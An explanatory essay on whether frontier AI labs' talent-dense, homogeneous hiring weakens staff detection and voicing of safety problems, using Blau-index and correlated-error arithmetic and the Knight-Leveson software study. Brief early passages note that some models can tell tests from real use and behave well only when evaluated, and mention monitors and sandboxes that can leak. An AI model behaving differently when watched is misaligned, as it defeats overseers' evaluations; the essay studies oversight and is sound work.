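# Elite hiring and safety dissent in frontier AI labs

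## What the question asks

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. "General" means one model can write software, answer a medical question and work through a long job on a computer by itself. *California SB 53* (2025), cited here from an unofficial copy in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the law's heavier duties apply only if the company also took in more than $500 million the year before.

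Frontier labs prefer small teams of exceptional people to larger teams of good ones, on the theory that a few outstanding researchers get more done. They call a high share of exceptional people in a team "talent density". The question is whether hiring this way makes it less likely that somebody notices a safety problem, says so and gets it fixed. This question contains several smaller ones, which may have different answers.

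### What the staff have to catch

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which are harms from very wide use, such as lost jobs. A lab's own staff can do most about malicious use and malfunctions. A model might show a novice how to make a pathogen, or find security flaws in a hospital's software for anyone who asks. It might also confidently write bad code or, in the extreme case, act outside anyone's control. SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons, crime without human supervision, or loss of control.

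These problems arise at different stages of a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate defences for research, internal deployment and release. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). During internal deployment, staff are already using a model that the public cannot. The problems to catch therefore include a leaky sandbox, a gap in a monitor and a filter that fails to block a reworded request.

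It also includes bad tests, which are harder to catch because nothing visibly breaks. Labs decide whether a model is safe to release largely by running evaluations, which test what the model can do and what it tends to do. The results do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". Some models can also tell a test from real use, so a good result may show only that the model behaved well during the test.

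*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, now review most of the work of other agents. It also reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. Senior people still decide whether to train, deploy or release models. For now, automated review seems more likely to raise the importance of staffing than to lower it, since fewer people check the work, and those who set up the monitors presumably pass on their own sense of what is worth looking for.

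### What safety dissent looks like

Safety dissent is an objection by staff, raised inside or outside the company, that a model, plan or practice is unsafe. Most of it is probably mundane, such as a comment on a test report asking why the testers skipped a step. Staff may also message a manager, file an anonymous report or refuse to sign off. Dissent can also go outside the company, through a disclosure to a regulator, an open letter such as the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions, or a public resignation of the kind that prompted the news story *'Gambling with our lives'*.

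Outsiders mainly see the public end of that range. A comment that leads to a fix the same afternoon leaves no public trace, and neither does a worry that nobody voices. The absence of resignations alone therefore doesn't show whether a lab's review works or its people keep quiet.

Dissent also has to be genuine, meaning that the objector believes the objection. A manager can get objections on schedule by appointing a devil's advocate to argue against a plan, but everyone knows that person is playing a part. Whether this works as well as genuine dissent is an empirical question, and the answer affects whether a lab can fix a shortage of dissent through procedure or has to hire people who will dissent.

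### Able, and alike

Elite homogeneity describes a staff that is both highly selected for ability and alike in training, networks, beliefs or incentives. People who argue about elite hiring tend to conflate these two properties, but either can occur without the other. A lab could hire brilliant people from six different fields, or mediocre people who all had the same training. The same hiring process can also produce both. If interviews reward a single style of problem-solving and current staff recommend their friends, the people hired will be strong and will resemble each other. But a lab could instead raise its standards and widen its search at the same time.

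How many serious flaws two reviewers both miss depends on their individual ability and on their error correlation, the degree to which people who review the same work miss the same problems. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of serious flaws. If their misses are independent, both will overlook the same flaw 1% of the time. If they have identical blind spots, the figure is 10%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. A weaker pair can therefore catch more flaws than a stronger one. Two people who each miss 20%, independently, jointly miss 4%, while two who each miss 5%, and always the same 5%, jointly miss 5%. These numbers are invented, and real reviewers fall somewhere between independent and identical.

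Researchers who study teams usually sort diversity into three types: demographic (traits such as age or nationality), job-related (function or tenure) and cognitive (ways of thinking, education or personality). Demographic diversity gets the most attention, partly because it is easy to count. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), for instance, describes AI research as dominated by white and Asian, English-speaking men. Four other similarities between team members look more directly relevant to catching a flawed safety test.

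- **Discipline.** People trained in machine learning know a great deal about machine learning. Whether they know how a burglar, a virologist or an accident investigator thinks is another matter, and many do not even know the safety literature of their own field. Only about a fifth of the AI experts surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources.
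- **University and employer networks.** Former members of one research group share tricks, and also customs about how much testing is enough. They know whom an objection would embarrass. Hiring more safety specialists does not automatically help, because that community is itself close-knit: *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites an ethnography of it by Ahmed and colleagues that raised the risk of an "epistemic monoculture", in which everyone reasons from the same ideas.
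- **Beliefs about AI risk.** Lab staff interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) spoke of "deep believers" leaving academia for the labs. Belief can cut either way. Someone who thinks AI could be catastrophic has a reason to look hard for trouble. The same person may also think that a less careful rival is close behind, and then nearly any release looks defensible.
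- **Financial stake.** Employees who hold shares in the company all lose something together if a release slips. This fits none of the three standard headings, and a lab creates it through pay more than through its choice of people.

### Detection, voice and uptake

A problem gets fixed in three steps. Someone notices it (detection), someone says so (voice), and someone with authority acts (uptake). The chance that a problem gets fixed is the chance that someone notices it, times the chance that those who notice it speak up, times the chance that their objection leads to action.

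Because the steps multiply, a loss at one can cancel a gain at another. For example, a lab would fix 24% of serious flaws if its staff noticed 80% of them, spoke up about 60% of what they noticed and got action on half of what they raised. If it then hired sharper people who noticed 95% but spoke up about only 40% because they were closer to one another, and who still got action on half of what they raised, it would fix 19%. In practice the steps also affect one another, since people who have seen several warnings ignored may stop raising them and may stop looking for flaws.

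Whether staff raise safety concerns, and whether anyone acts on them, depends on culture and formal procedures as well as courage. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes safety culture as a "permitting frame" that allows a junior pilot or operator to override a senior one when safety demands it. In the lab that *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes, staff report worrying model behaviour over an internal chat system and colleagues decide how hard to investigate, under a safety executive and board-level oversight. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), an advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides, so leadership can reject an objection even if it persuaded every expert who heard it.

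Suppose a lab plans to release a model on Thursday. Six people have tested whether it could help an amateur with dangerous biology, and the score is well under the company's limit. But the testers gave the model one try at each question, and a determined user could ask fifty times and keep the best answer, so the score understates what the model can do. Anthropic disclosed a similar problem in an October 2024 update to its Responsible Scaling Policy (first published as Anthropic, 2023). Some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques of this sort, though the company thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

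Ability helps with detection, because a strong tester has probably seen scores rise with repeated tries. But if all six testers learned testing in the same research group, where one try was the custom, a score from a single try will look normal to all of them. A security engineer, used to attackers who try repeatedly, might question it right away, but might also have failed the lab's machine-learning interview.

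Sometimes no one person has all the facts needed to see the flaw. One tester may know that the run allowed the model a single try, while another knows from a different project that this model improves sharply with more tries. Neither fact is alarming alone, but together they suggest the test understated the model's ability. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a group decision whose right answer appears only when members combine facts that each holds alone. Even a group of brilliant people will miss the flaw if they spend the meeting discussing what they all already know.

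Suppose one tester works out on Tuesday night that there is a problem. Because of selective hiring, the tester has standing offers from two rivals and can risk a quarrel at work. Selective hiring also means the tester has five colleagues whose judgement they respect. None of the five sees a problem, so the tester naturally concludes, "I must be missing something". That would be sound if the five had checked independently, but if they all absorbed the same custom, their agreement should count as closer to one opinion than five.

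Suppose the tester speaks anyway, and the objection reaches the executive who decides on the release. A shared background helps, because the executive can follow the argument in five minutes and knows that the tester is credible. But if everyone in the room also shares the belief that a worse company will release first, they may see a two-week delay as a safety risk in itself and release the model on Thursday, with a note to rerun the test later.

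### The two hypotheses

The blind-spot hypothesis is that similar experts miss the same things and agree too soon, even if none of them is timid or dishonest. Because they start from the same assumptions, they agree before anyone has had to defend the conclusion, and quick agreement among very able people feels like confirmation. Selecting people for their beliefs would make this worse, and a venture capitalist writing in Brookings' *Researchers United?* warns of an urge at some labs to hire only "true believers" who will be less critical. If the hypothesis is right, less skilled outsiders should regularly find flaws that a lab's whole staff overlooked, and hiring one more top expert of the usual kind should add little.

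The leverage hypothesis is that able, scarce and mission-driven staff notice more problems and are secure enough to object. The Brookings essay makes this case at length, so its author evidently sees both dangers and strengths in the same workforce. The argument is that very few people can push the best models further, and losing them could be fatal to a lab, so management has to listen. They are also closest to the technology and know which fixes would work. Those who joined for the mission have a reason to object that a bonus does not remove. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) likewise describes elite researchers as leading dissent in their companies. If the hypothesis is right, objections should come disproportionately from the strongest staff, and labs should change course when those people object.

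Both could be true, because blind spots mainly affect whether staff notice a flaw, while leverage mainly affects whether they raise it and whether the lab acts on it. But leverage can't help with a flaw nobody has noticed. It may also belong only to a few dozen stars, while the typical employee is able but replaceable. The Brookings author concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, and that when people resign, others take their place, "often with similar ideas". Staff with enough leverage to force a delay could also use it to force a launch.

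The hypotheses conflict most directly over whether a very able person among very able, like-minded peers feels secure enough to object, or outnumbered by people worth deferring to.

### What evidence there is

Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of the effect inside a frontier lab. Such a study would need teams of similar ability whose members are alike to different degrees, a set of known flaws, and a record of who noticed each flaw, who spoke up and what happened next. Labs have some of this data in their review comments and incident logs, but outsiders don't.

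The existing evidence is indirect and comes from several sources. Psychologists have run experiments on how groups share information and treat dissenters, usually with strangers and low stakes. Other researchers have measured how often skilled people make the same mistakes, using cases where the right answer later became known. The labs have left a public record of letters, departures and risk reports, with real stakes but no comparison group. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on "speak-up culture" using their written policies, but a written promise of protection is weak evidence of what happens to the person who relies on it. Surveys come closer to measuring behaviour. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports one from a marketing agency, which covered workers' silence and their reasons for it but not how their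 employers had hired.

An experiment can isolate the effect of similarity on a group, but it cannot reproduce a release deadline at a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The labs' record includes such deadlines, but the effects of hiring are mixed with those of pay, secrecy and the fear of losing one's job.

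## Establish how alike a lab's staff are

Labs publish much more about how able their staff are than about how alike they are. Outsiders have to judge how similar staff are from careers pages, a share prospectus, job adverts and patchy data on who has moved where. These sources show how labs choose people and roughly where those people come from, but not who attends safety test reviews.

### The case for talent density

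In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for talent density. He imagined one company of 100 people, all "super smart, motivated and aligned with the mission", and another of 1,000, of whom 200 fit that description and 800 are random employees of big technology firms. Amodei favoured the smaller company, even though the larger one has twice as many such people. He argued that people inspire and trust one another when they see only talented, dedicated colleagues. Without that trust, he said, a company needs "a lot of processes and a lot of guardrails", and somebody has to settle the political fights.

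This is a good argument against hiring 800 people at random, but it gives little reason to hire people who are alike, since Amodei never compares 100 similar stars with 100 equally able people from different backgrounds. Belief is the exception. The standard includes alignment with the mission, so a lab that applied it strictly would end up with staff who agree about what the company is for.

The argument also relies on trust to replace process. That probably helps when the task is shipping code. But a second signature on a test report is a process too, and it is useful because it doesn't depend on the reviewers trusting each other. (In fairness, Amodei was complaining about office politics, not safety review.)

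Mark Zuckerberg told investors on a 2025 earnings call that Meta was building "an elite, talent-dense team" (Meta, 2025). The Stack quoted his explanation from the same call, that frontier research needs "the smallest group that can hold the whole thing in their head". If a team managed this, hidden profiles would be rare, because no member would hold a fact that the others lacked. It is doubtful that any team does, given how much goes into a modern model. CTech reported that Zuckerberg later claimed the "highest talent density in the industry", which is hard to check because no lab appears to publish a way of measuring it.

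In a 2025 talk, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, advised keeping teams small so that a growing company doesn't slow down (Sequoia Capital, *LIVE*, 2025).

### What the interviews select for

The labs say they don't care much about degrees. OpenAI's *Interview guide* describes the company as "not credential-driven" and open to people who aren't yet specialists but learn quickly. Anthropic says on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that about half its technical staff have PhDs and about half had no prior machine learning experience. Amodei said on the podcast that Anthropic had hired many physicists because they learn fast. Amodei also considered open-mindedness the most important quality in a researcher, and thought experience in the field often hindered it.

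That mix of backgrounds appears wider than the blind-spot hypothesis assumes, but a lab can drop its degree requirement and still reward one style of thinking. OpenAI's residency for newcomers has no formal education requirement, yet Fortune (2025) reported that it keeps an "extremely high technical bar" in maths and programming, as high as the one for full-time staff. A self-taught programmer and a physicist who both meet that standard at least share strong maths and programming skills.

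Preparing for interviews probably makes staff even more alike. OpenAI's candidates go through a résumé review, introductory calls and a skills test, and then typically four to six hours of interviews with four to six people. The guide recommends the same deep-learning textbook to all of them. Some applicants to Anthropic reportedly spend more than $4,000 on private coaching (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). Coaching can include mock interviews with engineers from top AI companies, so candidates practice giving answers that insiders consider good.

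Anthropic also gives every candidate a culture interview. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the company nominates an employee to run it from suggested questions, not a full script. Candidates discuss a moral quandary they have faced. Some have also had to say how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, that they admitted they would not be happy and the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer".

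A lab that filters on this question selects for people with similar beliefs. This similarity ought to favour safety dissent, since people who answer sincerely have accepted that safety may cost them their shares. But sincerity is hard to judge, because the preferred answer was always easy to guess and since August 2026 anyone can read about the question in the news. The interview might also screen out people who doubt that Anthropic's own strategy is safe. That would be a real loss, but outsiders don't know how interviewers treat such candidates.

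### How small is the team?

The companies are no longer small. Pasricha, in *Pro Weekly*, counted 300 people at Anthropic in late 2023, up from 85 at the start of the year, and 770 at OpenAI, up from 375 that February. Amodei estimated in the podcast that Anthropic then grew to 900 or 950 during 2024. He said the company had deliberately slowed its hiring because there seemed to be "an inflection point around a thousand".

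The slowdown didn't last. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024, according to *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026). By the end of September 2026 it had 5,300, a figure *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) takes from the company's S-1, the document filed before selling shares to the public. Even if nobody from 2024 had left, more than four in five of Anthropic's staff must have joined in those 21 months.

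Headcounts for the other labs are worse. OpenAI's UK accounts show an average of 110 staff in 2025 (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*), but they cover only the British arm. Altman said in January 2026 that OpenAI planned to "dramatically slow down" its growth because AI lets each employee do more (Gairola, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Plans To 'Dramatically Slow Down' Hiring*), but that plan doesn't show how many people work there. Alphabet's headcount covers the whole group, not just Google DeepMind. Press estimates are a poor substitute. In late August 2026, Fore gave Anthropic "more than 2,500 employees", less than half the number the company reported for a date five weeks later.

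Many of the new people don't build models. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the labs' open roles in early March 2026. Sales and related work made up 31% of them at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, while research made up 12% and 7%. Fore found a similar share for research at Anthropic in August, counting over 60 roles in AI research and engineering out of more than 500. These figures count adverts, though, and Denain and Hutcheson warn that one listing might produce ten hires or none.

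If 12% of Anthropic's 5,300 staff did research, that would be about 640 people. The true share is probably higher, since the surge in sales hiring is recent. Either way, "a small, highly selected team" can at most describe groups inside the research organisation. Those groups matter most for safety review, so a company-wide average is the wrong measure, because hiring 500 salespeople would make a lab's staff more varied without adding anyone who would question a biology test.

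### Where staff come from

The best-known data on moves between labs comes from SignalFire, a venture capital firm. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the firm found OpenAI's engineers were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI.

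These ratios don't show how many engineers moved, since eight moves against one gives the same ratio as 800 against 100. They also predate much of Anthropic's hiring. And SignalFire, which presumably works from public career profiles, can see that an engineer changed employer but not why. Engineers may be sorting themselves by belief. Former OpenAI employees who reportedly worried about safeguards founded Anthropic, and its safety commitments seem to have attracted others since. If engineers are sorting this way, each move makes both labs more uniform in belief without changing the mix across the industry. But engineers also had more ordinary reasons to move, such as a popular product, more autonomy and shares that were rising fast.

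Leading AI labs recruit from one another. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes labs "hiring from the same small pool of researchers" and gives examples from 2026. Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, left Google for Anthropic. But a few prominent moves don't show what share of ordinary researchers came from a rival. Axios also counts more than 400 former Apple employees at OpenAI, but many of them may work on hardware, since Denain and Hutcheson found 15 open roles there for a consumer device. Hardware hires would add little variety to a team that tests models.

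Someone who moves between labs may notice that a testing custom at the new lab is odd, because they have seen how another lab does it. This only works if the labs' customs differ. If the same few hundred people keep circulating, they may bring the same habits to every lab.

### How likeness arises without a plan

A lab can end up with similar staff even if nobody there wants it. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider explained how with the attraction-selection-attrition model in *The People Make the Place* (1987). People apply to organisations that seem to suit them (attraction), organisations hire the applicants who seem to fit (selection), and those who turn out not to fit tend to leave (attrition).

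Even mild filters add up. Suppose the people qualified for a job divide evenly between those who think a lab is reckless and those who don't. The worried group are half as likely as the others to apply, and those who do apply pass interviews 80% as often because they seem less keen. They will make up 29% of hires. If 40% of them then leave within two years, compared with 20% of the others, they will make up 23% of those who remain. These numbers are invented, but the worried group's share could shrink this way without any interviewer asking about risk or any manager pushing people out.

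Schneider and colleagues tested the model in 1998 on about 13,000 managers at 142 American organisations and found that personality types clustered by organisation. This supports the general idea but is weak evidence about beliefs or training. The managers also worked in ordinary industries, where few people refuse a job because they think the product might be catastrophic.

Self-selection by belief is probably stronger at a frontier lab. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT’s First Two Years* (2025), Altman recalled that OpenAI's original pitch was "just come build AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can). He said this was so heretical that it filtered out 99% of the world and left only talented, original thinkers. It may well have done that, but it also selected for people who thought AGI was possible and wanted to build it. People who thought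 building it was a terrible idea could choose not to apply, and hiring data doesn't include people who never apply.

The pitch is no longer a fringe view, so it now selects for different people. Axios reports that Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining Anthropic for the right reasons. Beliefs may be getting more varied as the company grows, though perhaps not in a way that encourages dissent. Someone who joined for the money shares fewer assumptions with the founders, but also has less reason to risk a quarrel over safety.

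Selection also makes staff alike. For *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), the sociologist Lauren Rivera interviewed 120 people who hired for elite law firms, investment banks and consultancies, and observed recruitment inside one firm. More than half of the interviewees ranked cultural fit as the most important criterion at the interview stage, and they largely meant shared leisure pursuits, background and manner.

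Frontier labs test skill more directly than the firms Rivera studied, which leaves interviewers less room to favor people like themselves in a coding interview. They have more room in a loosely scripted conversation about values, where an interviewer trying to judge commitment to the mission may end up judging whether the candidate talks about AI the way colleagues do. Nobody has published a study like Rivera's on a frontier lab, so this possibility is a reason to look at how a lab runs its culture interview, not a finding about any lab.

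Referrals from current staff add to the effect. Before announcing her start-up, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, built a team of 60 that included 20 people from OpenAI, according to Nolan's 2025 article. Unfortunately, established labs don't seem to publish what share of their hires come through staff referrals, which would be one of the easier numbers to act on.

Staff can also become more alike after they join. Amodei spends up to 40% of the working day on company culture, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*. Rapid growth works against this, because hundreds of recruits who arrive together from another company may keep its habits, whatever the chief executive says. Most of Anthropic's staff joined less than two years ago, so attrition has had little time to make them more alike, and who applies and who gets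 hired should matter more for now.

### Putting a number on it

The usual measure of variety in a team is the Blau index, after the sociologist Peter Blau. Sort the team into groups, square each group's share of the team, add up the squares and subtract the total from one:

B = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

Here p₁ is the share of the team in group 1, and k is the number of groups. A score of 0 means everyone belongs to the same group. The highest score is 1 − 1/k, when all the groups are the same size, which is 0.5 for two groups and 0.75 for four. The index is also the chance that two people picked at random belong to different groups, if the same person can be picked twice.

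In an invented example, a team of 20 people tests models at Anthropic. Seventeen trained in machine learning, one in physics, one in computer security and one in biology. Four joined from Google DeepMind, four from OpenAI, four from Meta, four from universities, two from Apple and two from start-ups.

| Grouping | Sum of squared shares | Blau index | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline | 0.85² + 3 × 0.05² = 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
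| Previous employer | 4 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.1² = 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

This team is almost as varied as it could be in previous employers, but two members picked at random will have trained in the same discipline nearly three times out of four. A lab that said the team came from all over the industry would be right, and so would a critic who said it was mostly machine-learning people.

The choice of groups also changes the score. If the 12 people from DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta count as one group, "other AI labs", the employer score falls from 0.82 to 0.58. The lower score may be fairer if the three companies test models in similar ways. Anyone comparing two labs therefore has to use the same groups for both, and should choose them before seeing the scores.

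The index also does not account for what each discipline is good for. Replacing two of the machine-learning people with either two security engineers or two physicists would raise the discipline score from 0.27 to 0.41, although the security engineers are more likely to spot a leaky sandbox. The score can show that a team is lopsided, but someone still has to decide which missing knowledge matters. Measuring how far a higher score reduces the flaws that everyone misses would require evidence about actual errors.

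### What outsiders cannot see

Anthropic's published figures illustrate the limits of a company-wide measure of how alike staff are. If half the technical staff had no prior machine-learning experience, the index for that split is 0.5, the maximum for two groups. The index would be the same whether every team was an even mix or half the teams had only people with machine-learning experience and the other half had only people without it. In the second case, each team would score 0. The figure also describes people's experience when they joined. A physicist who has spent two years learning evaluation from colleagues may now share most of their habits.

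Employees' beliefs are even harder to establish. Nolan's 2026 article reports that Anthropic warned investors of lower morale and departures if employees, many of whom joined for its safety mission, came to feel that it was not living up to its values. So the company thinks belief in the mission is common enough to be a business risk. But a prospectus lists nearly every conceivable risk, and "many" could mean a third of the staff or nearly all of them. The warning also doesn't show how many employees think the next model is dangerous, or how many think a delay would only help a rival.

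The lab could answer most of this in an afternoon. For each group that reviews safety tests or advises on a release, it could list every member's discipline, previous employer and length of service, how they were hired, including any referral, and where they learned to test models. An outside assessor with access could then calculate the index for each group and see which kinds of training are missing. Measuring beliefs would require an anonymous survey asking how likely staff think serious harm is and whether they think a short delay makes the world safer. Answers from a group of six could often be traced to individuals, so the lab would probably have to survey a whole department and accept results that are less precise about each group.

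## Estimate how many problems similar experts miss together

A team's mix of disciplines and employers is only a proxy for how often every reviewer misses the same serious flaw, which matters because reviewers can't object to a flaw they haven't seen. That rate depends on how many flaws each reviewer misses and how correlated their errors are. The calculation is simple, but the result is very sensitive to the correlation, which nobody has published for a lab.

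### From two reviewers to five

For two reviewers there is an exact formula. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply it to pairs of AI models, but it works equally well for people:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of flaws that each reviewer misses, and ρ (rho) is the error correlation. It is 0 if the reviewers' misses are unrelated and 1 if they miss the same flaws. The product p₁p₂ is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest is the extra overlap from correlation. If the earlier pair, who each miss 10% of flaws, have a correlation of 0.3, then 3.7% of flaws are missed by both, compared with 1% for independent reviewers and 10% for identical ones.

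With more than two reviewers, the calculation requires an assumption about why reviewers miss the same flaws. The beta-binomial model assumes that some flaws are harder to see than others. Almost any reviewer would notice a test that crashed halfway, but nearly all of them might miss a flaw outside the team's training. If each reviewer has probability q of missing a given flaw, and they check it independently, all n of them miss it with probability qⁿ.

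The model then averages qⁿ over all flaws, assuming that q follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, a and b, set the curve's shape. Its mean, a/(a + b), is the share of flaws a typical reviewer misses, p. The correlation between any two reviewers' misses, ρ, works out at 1/(a + b + 1). The average of qⁿ is a standard result:

P(all n miss) = a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1)

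The inputs are p and ρ, which give a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ. Each fraction is the chance that the next reviewer misses a flaw, given that all earlier reviewers missed it. As ρ falls towards 0, every fraction approaches p and the product approaches pⁿ.

This example uses invented numbers. Five machine-learning specialists review a safety test, and each misses 30% of flaws. If their misses were independent, the team would miss 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of flaws. At a correlation of 0.3, a is 0.7 and b is about 1.63. The five fractions are then 30%, 51%, 62%, 69% and 74%, which multiply to about 4.9%. Out of 1,000 flaws, the team would miss about 49 instead of two or three.

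Suppose a mixed team has five weaker reviewers from different fields. Each misses 40% of flaws, but the correlation between their misses is only 0.05, so about 1.9% of flaws get past all five. Each reviewer would have to miss about 50% of flaws for the team to do as badly as the specialists.

| Error correlation | All five miss, if each misses 30% | All five miss, if each misses 40% |
|---|---|---|
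| 0 | 0.24% | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| 0.15 | 1.9% | 4.3% |
| 0.3 | 4.9% | 9.0% |

At any given correlation, the more able team does better, so the case for the mixed team depends entirely on its lower correlation. The two teams would do equally well if the specialists' correlation were 0.15 instead of 0.3, or if the mixed team's rose to about 0.17 while the specialists' stayed at 0.3.

Adding a sixth specialist of the same kind cuts the share of flaws the whole team misses from 4.9% to about 3.8%. Adding an outsider who catches only half of all flaws, but whose misses are independent of the team's, cuts it to about 2.5%. The sixth specialist helps less because they catch 70% of all flaws but only about 22% of those the other five have missed. By this arithmetic, even an independent outsider who caught just a quarter of flaws would help slightly more than a sixth specialist.

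Full independence is a generous assumption, though, because some flaws are hard for everyone to catch. A real outsider who catches half of all flaws would probably catch less than half of those that five specialists missed. The relevant measure is the share of the team's missed flaws that a new reviewer would catch.

### Are these correlations realistic?

The example probably overstates the mixed team's advantage. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasting, gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation between human forecasters' errors. The specialists' 0.3 is at the top of that range, and the mixed team's 0.05 is below it. With correlations of 0.2 for the specialists and 0.1 for the mixed team, the specialists do slightly better, jointly missing 2.7% of flaws compared with the mixed team's 3.0%. Forecasting also differs from reviewing because a forecaster can be slightly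 wrong, while a reviewer either sees a flaw or doesn't.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) offers another rough guide. Using language puzzles that 100 people had each answered, it estimated that ten people's answers carried as much information as four to six independent votes. This implies a correlation of very roughly 0.1 to 0.15. But these were crowd workers, and people who trained and work together may well be more alike.

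The beta-binomial model itself fits one set of data reasonably well. Kohli also had nine AI models answer 1,000 of the puzzles. On average they got 32% wrong, and their errors had a correlation of 0.39. From those two numbers, the formula predicts that all nine would be wrong on 4.7% of puzzles and all nine right on 29%. The observed figures were 5.1% and 29%.

It can still fail, because the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often a larger group misses the same flaw. For example, three reviewers might each miss half of all flaws, with no correlation between any two of them. If their misses are fully independent, all three miss the same 12.5% of flaws. But the same figures also fit two other patterns. If every flaw escapes either exactly one reviewer or all three, then all three miss the same 25%. If every flaw escapes either exactly two reviewers or none, the team misses nothing.

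*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and shows that it matters in practice. All 67 AI models in the study got the same 5.2% of maths problems wrong. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation (a Gaussian copula, not the beta-binomial) predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% represents just 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but an estimate based on pairs can understate how many problems a large group misses together.

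### Twenty-seven programs

Two people can work separately and still make the same mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from software engineering, where some engineers hoped to make programs reliable through N-version programming. In this method, several programmers write the same program without consulting each other, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the flaps on its A310, and a disagreement between them triggered a disconnection. Reliability calculations for such systems generally assumed that the versions would fail independently.

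Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not to discuss the work with one another. They emailed any questions about the specification, and answers that revealed a general flaw in it went to everyone.

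Each student got 15 worked examples for debugging. Each finished program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs for each with those of a heavily tested reference program, counting even one wrong output as a failure.

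Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post that redid the calculation. It happened 1,255 times. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and a program written in Irvine failed on all of them too, so it was useless as a check on those inputs.

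About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programs, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places, and the students did name similar parts as difficult. They also suggested that compilers and tests may catch individual slips but leave shared misconceptions behind. They doubted that the specification caused the shared faults, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities.

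In a follow-up, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures back to the code and found that some programmers had made equivalent logical errors. Others had made apparently different errors that caused failures on the same inputs, because certain special cases caused trouble in several parts of the program. So reviewers can miss the same flaw without sharing a misconception. The beta-binomial model makes roughly the same assumption, since its misses coincide only because some flaws are harder to find than others.

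Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and several former students fiercely criticized the experiment. They objected that it was a small classroom project with lax development methods and too little testing, and said their own experiments had found few identical faults. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* pointed out that Knight and Leveson's programs failed less often than those in the UCLA studies that had published failure rates. Knight and Leveson also found no sign that the UCLA studies had tested for independence. Counting identical faults was not enough, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input.

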